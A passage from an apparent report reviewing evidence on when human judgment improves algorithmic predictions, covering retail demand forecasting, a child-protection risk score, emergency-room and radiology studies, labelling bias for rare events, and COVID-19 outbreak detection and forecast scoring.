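It may therefore matter whether merchants change the decision or the forecast, but the two experiments can't establish how much. To find out, a retailer would have to randomly split one set of products, letting merchants veto decisions on some and adjust forecasts on the others. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* comes closer to this with a laboratory experiment and a field study that compare ways of using a planner's judgment. The most accurate methods let the algorithm learn how much weight to give that judgment. They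 were more accurate than adjusting the forecast directly or adding the judgment as another model input. So how the judgment is used affects accuracy, though it could affect profit differently.

### When an adjustment removes more error than it adds

Kesavan and colleagues give an exact condition for a merchant to improve forecasts. Let ε be the algorithm's error, its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment, a measure of how widely errors scatter, is

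var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. An adjustment that has nothing to do with the error has a covariance of zero and simply adds its own variance to the total. That is the cost of a false alarm. Merchants reduce the scatter only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

so having some relevant information is not enough. The information must outweigh the noise that comes with it.

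In the experiment, the merchants' adjustments reduced the variance of the forecast errors by 1,768. The adjustments had a variance of 2,361, so their covariance with the model's errors had to be below about −1,181 for them to help, and it was −2,065. The average adjustment was only 0.32, so the merchants didn't gain by moving every forecast in the same direction. They raised forecasts for some products and lowered them for others, and were right often enough to reduce the variance overall.

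Merchants improved accuracy almost entirely on new products. Adjusted for the number of stores, the mean squared error for growth-stage products was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 with merchants. For established products it was 2.26 and 2.25, even though merchants had changed the forecasts of about four in five of them, typically by 13% to 17%. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage. Merchants also raised profits on established products with high margins, though the evidence that they improved accuracy there is much weaker. An error on a high-margin product costs more than the same error on a low-margin one, but a plain average of forecast errors counts both equally.

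### New products at a Chinese online retailer

A third experiment contradicts the idea that people are most useful with new products. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) studied a multinational maker of consumer goods that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The manufacturer's six-step forecasting system estimates, among other things, how much of national demand will come from this retailer and from each region, and sets the weight given to the retailer's own forecast.

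The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement and kept them there for 50 weeks. The system ran alone for 873 products. Forecasters could intervene in the two main steps, the regional shares and the weighting, for 746 products, and they took part in all six steps for the other 269. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail. A product counted as new during its first six months on sale.

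The results are average errors as a multiple of actual demand, so 0.50 means the forecast was off by half of what customers bought.

| Product and forecast range | System alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

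Full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error for new products at short range, but halved it for established products at long range. Revilla and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forecasters' knowledge of how products usually age and of promotions, stock and factory changes that the data did not capture. They suggest that the error grew for new products because people mistook noise in a few weeks of sales for a trend.

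The average error of 1.99, or 199% of demand, is possible only if some forecasts were far too high. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100% of demand, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Enthusiasm for a launch would produce such overestimates.

These figures have wide margins of error, with a standard error of 0.50 on the 1.99. They come from the last of the 50 weeks alone, and if new products were spread evenly across the groups, only about 70 of them had full human involvement. Still, this experiment is the most direct evidence on where to intervene, because the researchers deliberately varied the point of intervention within one company. In three of the four rows, people who could change two steps did better than people who could change all six.

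The car-parts merchants helped with new products, whereas these forecasters did harm. The difference is more likely due to what each group knew than to the choice of measure, since the merchants also reduced forecast error. Manufacturers had told the merchants about demand that was not yet in the retailer's data. In China, the model already received the retailer's demand signals and the scheduled promotions, so the forecasters had less to add about a product that had just gone on sale.

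### A new product in an unchanged world

Forecasting demand for a new product is a different problem from forecasting after a novel change, although the model has little relevant history in either case. If the bus company from the earlier example opens a new line, it has no passenger counts for that line, but similar districts give it a reasonable first guess because people there still choose between bus and car as they always have. When the factory closes, the company has years of counts for the old line, but they are misleading.

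A product launch may change only the inputs to a forecasting model (virtual drift), but a novel change alters how those inputs relate to demand (real drift), often for thousands of products at once.

Software can recognise a new product from its launch date, so a retailer can write a rule that sends every launch to a merchant. A changed environment, however, doesn't show in the sales data until errors build up. Launches are routine, and a merchant who has handled hundreds of them has learned from the results, while nobody gets that much practice with pandemics. The success of the car-parts merchants is good evidence that people with outside information can make up for missing data, but much weaker evidence that they would notice when a long and apparently healthy sales history no longer predicted demand.

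Revilla and colleagues measure uncertainty by product age. They found that people did worst under "high uncertainty", but this means a new product, such as a shampoo that has been on sale for three months, not a market in upheaval.

### Which adjustments help

Large collections of ordinary forecasts give a better idea than experiments of how often an individual adjustment is right. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) examined 30 million forecasts at a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one store on one day of 2019. Planners did not improve accuracy on average. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and half of the changes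 helped.

Planners paid particular attention to price, freshness and discounts. They often corrected for a discount or the weather when the system had already done so, counting the same effect twice. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and more often right. When planners knew something that the system could not, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that their change improved the forecast rose above 70%.

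*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, which examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, also found that raising a forecast was much less likely to help than cutting it. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies, but small ones often made forecasts worse. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Cuts usually helped in these studies too, especially large ones.

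The usual explanation, optimism, is probably right. Small changes may do harm because planners feel they ought to do something, whereas a planner who changes a forecast by half normally has a reason. However, cuts may look more accurate than they are because of the empty shelves described earlier. Suppose the system forecasts 40 sales, a planner cuts this to 25, and the shop then stocks 25 units and sells them all. The shop records 25 sales, so the planner looks perfectly accurate even if 40 customers came. When a planner wrongly raises a forecast, the unsold goods reveal the error. Researchers have to correct for stock-outs before they can tell good judgment from this effect.

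Some overrides have little to do with information. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode the model in 48% of decisions, and in 38% of all decisions they overrode it when they probably should not have. So only about one override in five was justified, well below the half that Campagner and colleagues' condition requires for a team to be more accurate than its model. The managers' overrides did help with new products and volatile demand. But 37% of their overrides for independently owned stores were downward, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. The independent owners were careful with cash and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. Managers went along with the owners, and the stores went without products that would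 probably have sold.

Planners also respond to how accurate the model has been. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners made larger corrections after poor forecasts and smaller ones as the system improved. They reacted more strongly to errors from a system labelled AI than to the same errors from a traditional model.

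This habit could help after a novel change, since planners would step in more just as the model began to fail. But a planner who waits for bad forecasts detects the change as late as a monitoring rule would. McKinley and colleagues advise planners to intervene only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a strike at a supplier.

### Few studies of a sudden shock

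Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary trading. The grocery data end in 2019, and the car-parts experiments average over many months and products. As the invented override example showed, poor average results from overrides in quiet periods don't settle whether a retailer should allow them.

The spring of 2020 would have been the obvious time to test planners' overrides. Supply Chain Management Review's *Demand Planning in a Crisis* reports that forecasting had become fairly routine for many planners when the pandemic brought unprecedented jumps and falls in demand. Researchers have studied sales in that period, but mostly to compare forecasting methods. For instance, *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises* (Tabak Kizgin, Alp and colleagues, 2025) tested machine-learning models on the sales of a Turkish women's clothing retailer. Very few studies isolate what planners'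 overrides achieved in a sudden shock, and none of the field studies above does.

*Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* suggests what planners could have contributed. It follows a French retailer's online sales week by week through early 2020. Sales were normal until week 6, fell steeply until week 13 and then climbed steadily. In week 18 the retailer had figures up to week 17, all from before or during the lockdown. The government had just announced that the lockdown would end at the start of week 20. Planners in France therefore knew when conditions would change again, but that date was not in the data of a model trained only on sales. Planners had no experience to help them predict how much people would buy once the shops reopened, and the model had no data on that either.

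The Chinese experiment may provide the best unused evidence, since the published analysis uses only the last of its 50 weeks. Those weeks ended in April 2020, so they cover both normal months and the first COVID-19 outbreak. Each product kept the same level of human involvement throughout, so comparing the three groups' errors before and after January 2020 would show whether the forecasters limited the increase in errors when demand changed.

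## Call workers and doctors who see what the risk score does not

Car-parts merchants improved on an algorithm when manufacturers had told them about demand that was not yet in the sales data. Callers and patients often give staff in public services and hospitals similar information that is not in any database. No researcher could ethically show these staff false risk scores to test whether they would notice, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally showed false scores to staff there.

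### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker either "screens in" a call, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Two statistical models use county records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate each child's chance of removal from home and of another call to the hotline. The worker sees the highest score for any child on the call. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

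After the launch, some of the live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the one the worker saw. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low. The researchers left out calls that the county must investigate by law, since workers had no choice about those.

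| What the worker saw | Share of calls screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls flagged as needing approval to screen out | 66% |
| Calls flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

So workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. Investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgment. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

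Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in these calls about as often as calls with a correct score. Even at the top, they sent 57% of the mistakenly flagged calls for investigation, compared with about 45% of all calls, although many of the flagged families were probably at above-average risk anyway.

A worker who never looked at the score would also seem to correct it, because the call and the records point towards the right answer. But workers did change after the tool was launched, screening in 71% of the calls that deserved the flag, up from 58%. That rate was about the same whatever score the worker had seen, which is hard to explain if the score itself caused the increase. Perhaps the tool's arrival led workers to read family histories more carefully.

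De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records mattered most, because they still held the correct information. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so people hired later might not do as well.

The workers corrected individual cases, apparently without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs. A worker who sees a low score beside a long family history has a good reason to override the score. But someone has to collect and compare dozens of such overrides to see that they have one cause, whether that cause is a fault in the tool or a change in the world.

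### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny study could not establish whether children were better off. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether children were better off when a score from a similar tool was available. They ran the trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide together which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly chose which households would have a score available. The trial covered 4,681 children.

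The tool used past records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It did not use the new allegation, which the team read aloud before looking at the score. Teams could ignore the tool, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the decision. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index, measured in standard deviations. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

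| Outcome | Change when the tool was available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits linked to substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a recorded diagnosis of maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |

The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them or the comparison of the worst 1%. All six outcomes improved, though none of the improvements was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. Other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100.

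Surprisingly, teams with the tool chose different children to investigate, without investigating more families or favouring children with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. Children the teams screened out also came to slightly less harm afterwards, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

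The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the current report to the family's past. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. This fits the idea that the Allegheny tool also drew workers' attention to the records.

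In the trial, people did better with the tool than without it. Complementarity also requires them to do better than the tool alone, but state law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favour the algorithm. Teams with the tool still did slightly better in most of the simulations, but the difference was within the margin of error. The simulated rule would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the tool did, with no clear gain in safety for those children.

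### A test for outside information

Most organisations have neither a convenient fault nor a randomised trial, but many keep records of what their experts predicted and what happened. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that needs only such records. Let X be the inputs available to the model, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

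H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

H₀ is the hypothesis that, among cases with the same inputs, the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. An expert can predict well even when H₀ is true, but only by using information already in the inputs.

To run the test, an analyst pairs cases that have identical or nearly identical inputs. For each pair, the analyst tosses a coin and swaps the expert's two predictions if it lands heads. The analyst counts the errors across all the cases, then repeats the shuffle and the count perhaps 1,000 times. If the expert has no outside information, the real predictions should do no better on average than the shuffled ones. If almost no shuffle does as well as the real predictions, the expert must know something that is not in the inputs.

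Suppose a doctor has decided whether to admit or send home each patient in ten matched pairs. In four pairs, both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping their decisions would not change the number of errors. In each of the other six, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them came to harm. The doctor admitted the patient who came to harm in five of these pairs and sent that patient home in the sixth.

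After the coin tosses, each of the six pairs has an even chance of being right or wrong, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results. One result has all six pairs right and beats the doctor, and six have five pairs right and tie. The test counts half of the ties, so the p-value is (1 + 3)/64, or about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. If the doctor had been right in all six pairs, no result could have beaten the doctor and only one could have tied, so the p-value would have been 0.8%.

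Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points from eight measurements and symptoms and accounts for the patient's sex. The researchers counted admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

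The doctors sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed care. But they admitted 86% of all patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but would have sent home 27% of those who needed care. A more cautious rule, admitting only patients with a score above 1, would have done about as well as the doctors. It would have been right 60% of the time and sent home 2% of those who needed care.

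The test nevertheless found that the doctors had outside information. Among 1,808 pairs, 66 swaps would have increased errors and only 4 would have reduced them (p < 0.001). The other 1,738 would have made no difference, largely because doctors admitted nearly everyone. Some pairs were not exact matches, but the result was similar for 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, where 42 swaps would have increased errors and 2 would have reduced them.

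A doctor can ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. A better model could use that fact whenever it is in the patient's record. The test therefore shows what the score's nine inputs leave out, some of which a computer could have used.

Admission can also affect the outcome, since patients at home cannot receive urgent hospital treatment. Alur and colleagues believe this matters little, because a different specialist decides on treatment and the data include patients who later return. The test cannot establish that overrides improve decisions, because an expert can pass it by using any detectable information, even if noise in the expert's judgments outweighs that information.

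### Using the expert where the model cannot tell cases apart

In a later method, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use the expert's judgment only where it adds something. They first choose a set of models that an organisation could realistically use. They then divide the cases into groups within which none of those models is much help. For every model f in the set and every group S,

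|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. The condition means that no model's predictions track the outcome within the group. Inside each group, the method fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. If that judgment has no relation to the outcome there, the line is flat and the method ignores the expert.

The researchers prove that the method's average squared error in a group will be lower than the best model's by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus an allowance of 2α. For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no model can tell which. The best model gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill, for an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor correctly identifies 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. The method predicts a 70% chance of illness for patients the doctor calls ill and 30% for the rest, which lowers the error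 to 0.21. The covariance between illness and the doctor's answers is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, and four times its square is 0.04, which equals the reduction in error.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested the idea on the diagnosis of partly or fully collapsed lungs from 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists and eight leading algorithms performed about equally well overall. But in a group of 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight algorithms reported a collapse every time, while the radiologists correctly saw no collapse in some of the healthy patients. All three radiologists beat every algorithm in this group on the researchers' chosen measure, a correlation between prediction and truth.

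The radiologists look less impressive when their errors are counted. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so each algorithm made 42 errors. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without a collapsed lung but missed 17 of the 106 with one, for a total of 41 errors. The other two made 51 and 41. The radiologists clearly knew something that the algorithms' yes-or-no answers did not contain, but using the radiologists' answers unaltered would have prevented almost no errors.

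Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the new method to the same emergency-room data and found seven groups of patients. Adding the doctors' decisions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, but the improvement was not significant. The groups are more useful for deferral, in which a system follows a rule for passing cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. For each group, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide.

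| Policy | Decisions automated | Patients needing care who are admitted | Other patients who are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide every case | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Automatic admission in the highest-risk group only | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The last policy would spare many people a hospital stay, but guidelines call for such rules to catch at least 99% of the patients who need care. Automatically admitting the highest-risk group meets that standard but changes nobody's treatment, because doctors already admitted all of those patients.

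Alur, Raghavan and Shah acknowledge that their method assumes a stable world. It learns from past cases how much to trust the expert on each group of cases, so it shares the weakness of judging overrides by their record in quiet years.

### Rare diseases on chest X-rays

People might keep an advantage in cases that are too rare for a model to learn. Radiologists study hundreds of uncommon conditions and can recognise some of them after a few examples, while a conventional model needs many labelled images of each one. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 227 radiologists, 324 patients and 79 diseases or abnormalities seen on chest X-rays.

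They compared the radiologists with two systems. CheXpert is a conventional model trained on labelled images, and it covers only 12 of the 79 conditions. CheXzero is a zero-shot model, which means it was not trained on labelled examples of each disease. It was trained on about 377,000 X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. To assess a new image for a disease, it compares how well the image matches two phrases, one stating that the disease is present and the other that it is absent.

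Agarwal and colleagues measured concordance, the chance that a reader ranks two patients in the same order as a panel of chest specialists. Random guessing would score 0.5. Over all 79 conditions, the radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero 0.67. CheXpert scored 0.72 on its 12 conditions, but those made up less than 60% of the positive findings. Even on the rarest of the 12, CheXzero did better than the radiologists. The researchers concluded that people had lost their advantage on rare conditions, at least on chest X-rays.

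The result is weaker for the rarest diseases. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel gave no patient more than a 50% chance of having the disease, so concordance measures how well someone ranked small probabilities rather than whether they found the disease. Ties count as half, so a radiologist who rounds several small chances down to zero gets little credit even if all those patients are healthy. Some conclusions also change under the study's other measure, the distance from the panel's estimate.

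CheXzero dates from 2022, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison also tests performance on rare findings rather than new ones, because CheXzero was trained on reports by radiologists who already had names for what they saw. When a disease first appears, there are no such reports to train on.

More recent evidence from radiology again favours outside information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient that the AI did not have, or both. The patient information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, treating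 their readings as independent counts that shadow twice. The grocery planners who corrected for a discount that was already in the forecast made much the same mistake.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Rarity also affects people, who tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon. Researchers have found this "prevalence effect" in radiology and airport baggage screening, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), which examines it in the labelling of medical images.

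They began with older experiments in which students looked for cancerous "blast" cells among images of white blood cells. The students knew in advance what share of the images showed blasts. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the blasts. As blasts became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

Part of this is sensible. Someone who knows that nine images in ten are harmless should want stronger evidence before answering yes, if both kinds of error are equally bad. In medicine they seldom are, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second look.

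A second opinion does not necessarily help, because everyone leans the same way. If each person has a chance p of recognising a target, and their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 0.4, this is only 0.35. Whenever p is below one half, a majority vote does worse than one person. In the students' data, larger groups missed more blasts when only 10% of the images contained one.

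Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. People received feedback on a third of the images they saw, which had known answers. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some groups, as in the real task, and 50% for others. Some people answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

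When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. A majority vote of nine people answering yes or no still missed 28% of the blasts. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, bringing the two rates much closer. Asking for probabilities also helped, because averaging nine estimates takes account of people's doubts, which are lost in a yes-or-no vote.

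The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. The correction turns a probability p into a new one, f(p), as follows:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The researchers used the images with known answers to find the values of α and β that best match the truth. If α is 1 and β is 1, for example, an estimate of 38% becomes 62%, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Correcting each person's estimates separately made the results worse, with misses near 60%, perhaps because each person had seen too few known images. But when the researchers averaged nine of these corrected estimates and corrected the average, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms to about 3%. They did not report the results of correcting only the average, which would be simpler. Image-recognition models trained on the labels showed the same pattern, so mistakes in labelling carried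 over into the models.

The prevalence effect is compatible with the broken-leg experiments, in which people saw too many exceptions. Because ordinary cases greatly outnumber rare ones, a person can miss many real exceptions and still report many false ones. For example, if 200 of 1,000 images show blasts, a person might miss 37.5% of the blasts and raise a false alarm on 12.5% of the other images, which are the midpoints of the ranges in the field experiment. That person would miss 75 blasts, correctly report 125 and raise 100 false alarms, so about 44% of the reports would be wrong.

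Allegheny's hotline workers screened in about 45% of calls and the emergency doctors admitted 86% of patients, so both were used to saying yes. Someone watching for an unprecedented change, however, may correctly answer "nothing has changed" every day for years. The DiagnosUs remedies depend on real targets with known answers. An event that has never happened provides none, so staff would have to practise on invented examples or on past changes of other kinds.

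## COVID-19: spotting the outbreak and forecasting its course

People who look out for new diseases have to stay alert through years of minor outbreaks. In the last week of December 2019, some of them, and some computer systems built for the same purpose, picked up reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. Researchers scored people and models on the same forecasts of how many people would fall ill, so the evidence on forecasting is better than the evidence on spotting the outbreak.

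### Who raised the alarm first

On the morning of 26 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, saw abnormalities in the lung scans of a couple and then of their son. Abnormal scans in three members of one family suggest a contagious disease. The hospital reported four such cases to the local disease-control centre the next day, according to *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses Between Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Avian Influenza in China*.

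Counting pneumonia reports would not have revealed the outbreak. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, a later search of public sources, found 11 reports from October to December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018.

Three services outside China then sent alerts. ProMED is an email list whose medical experts sift outbreak reports for about 85,000 subscribers. HealthMap, run by Boston Children's Hospital, is software that scans news and social media. BlueDot is a Toronto company that sells AI-based warnings.

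| When | Who | What they noticed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December, morning (Wuhan) | Zhang Jixian | Abnormal lung scans in three members of a family |
| 27 December (Wuhan) | Zhang's hospital | Four cases, to the local disease-control centre |
| 30 December (Wuhan) | Li Wenliang, a doctor at another hospital | A warning to former classmates in an online group |
| 30 December, about 7 p.m. (New York) | Marjorie Pollack, an editor at ProMED | Began work on an alert after receiving an email |
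| 30 December, 11:12 p.m. (Boston) | HealthMap | One line, with seven people in critical condition and an urgency of 3 out of 5 |
| 30 December, 11:59 p.m. | ProMED | 27 cases, seven of them severe, and a comparison with SARS, but no numerical rating |
| 31 December | BlueDot | A warning to its clients |

Doctors spotted the outbreak four days before the HealthMap software did, but HealthMap was the first to alert the public outside China. AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* reports that ProMED followed about half an hour later, though the gap is 47 minutes by the time stamp on ProMED's post. BlueDot, which got much of the press attention, came a day after HealthMap, according to Fortune (2020).

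HealthMap was fast because it processed news reports quickly. FluTrackers' *China original 2019 nCoV news thread* (2019), on a forum whose members translate outbreak reports, preserves a Chinese news item that also mentions seven critically ill patients. The item is stamped 12:01 p.m. on 31 December, which was 11:01 p.m. the previous evening in Boston. If HealthMap picked up that item, it took 11 minutes. But by then doctors had already recognised the cluster, and officials had counted the cases and told reporters.

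### What the alerts made of it

HealthMap's rating of 3 out of 5 didn't stand out, and its researchers took days to recognise the alert's importance. Pollack took the outbreak more seriously. In ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), she wrote that the social media chatter reminded her of the rumours before SARS, a coronavirus outbreak that killed 774 people in 2003. She had handled ProMED's reports on SARS. She asked whether the hospitals had tested for influenza and SARS and ruled out legionnaires' disease, and requested details of the patients and any contacts they shared.

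Although the virus was unprecedented, Pollack could recognise the pattern of its arrival, like the bus drivers who remember the last strike. The related posts listed under her alert include a request for information about pneumonia in the Chinese province of Guangdong, dated 10 February 2003, early in the SARS outbreak. A system could have compared the two posts, but it would have had only one or two such cases to learn from.

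She misjudged the local government, which she thought was being more open than it had been over SARS. The authorities had summoned Li for questioning within hours of his warning. As with the ozone hole, one success is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Automated systems raise false alarms too. AP compares these systems to car alarms, which go off easily and which people sometimes ignore. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate flu levels, and its estimates were too high from 2011 to 2013. In a *Science* article republished by the Pulitzer Center (2020), the computer scientist Elad Yom-Tov blames researchers for not retraining the system as people's searches changed. The system also counted searches for flu news as signs of infection.

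The alert services depend on each other, so the alerts were not really a race between people and machines. HealthMap helps run ProMED's website, and BlueDot uses ProMED's reports. The Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) points out that ProMED's editors can in turn consult HealthMap and BlueDot.

The first predictions came in early January, when a Toronto physician and BlueDot's founder used flight data to rank the places outside mainland China most closely connected to Wuhan. Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong ranked highest, and cases appeared there within days. The ranking worked because people were still travelling as usual. After Wuhan stopped outbound flights later that month, past itineraries were no longer a sound basis for forecasts.

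### How to score an uncertain forecast

Forecasters of an epidemic usually give a median and several ranges, each with a stated chance of containing the outcome. The usual measure of such forecasts is the weighted interval score, and lower is better. Take a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

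A forecaster therefore pays for wide ranges and pays more for missing. A miss costs 4 times the distance for a 50% range and 20 times for a 90% range. The full score combines K ranges with the error of the median m, where y is the outcome:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (score of range k)] / (K + ½)

Suppose two people forecast the number of cases and both give a median of 100,000. The cautious one gives a 50% range of 90,000 to 110,000 and a 90% range of 75,000 to 125,000. The confident one gives a 50% range of 98,000 to 102,000 and a 90% range of 95,000 to 105,000.

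| Forecaster | Score if 105,000 cases occur | Score if 120,000 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Confident | 2,800 | 17,800 |

Forecasters do best on average by reporting their real uncertainty. Researchers usually divide a forecaster's average score by a benchmark's, so a relative score below 1 means the forecaster beat the benchmark.

### People against models in four countries

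At the start of the pandemic, people could make forecasts before there were enough data to fit most models. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected experts' predictions in 13 surveys from February to May 2020, when few models made public predictions. Direct comparisons between people and models became possible once many teams submitted forecasts to shared collections called forecast hubs.

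In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022), people predicted weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 21 weeks from October 2020. Thirty-two people took part, 17 of whom called themselves experts, but most submitted only once. A typical forecast averaged six people's answers. The benchmark was the hub ensemble, which combined about five models from other teams.

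Two weeks ahead, the crowd's forecasts scored 11% better than the ensemble's for cases (a relative score of 0.89) but 26% worse for deaths (1.26). The crowd was also badly overconfident about cases. Its 90% ranges contained the outcome only 55% of the time at two weeks and 38% at four.

A larger follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), had less clear results. In it, 90 people made forecasts over 13 weeks in summer 2021, with a median of 17 taking part each week. Some forecast cases and deaths directly. Others forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), and a model converted this into forecasts of cases and deaths.

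The researchers also scored every forecast twice, once on the ordinary scale and once after taking logarithms. An error of 10,000 cases counts the same in a quiet week as at a peak on the ordinary scale. Taking logarithms makes the score depend on proportional error, so being 20% out counts about the same in either week.

| Human forecasts, two weeks ahead | Relative score for cases | Relative score for deaths |
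|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, ordinary scale | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, direct, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, direct, log scale | 0.96 | 0.99 |
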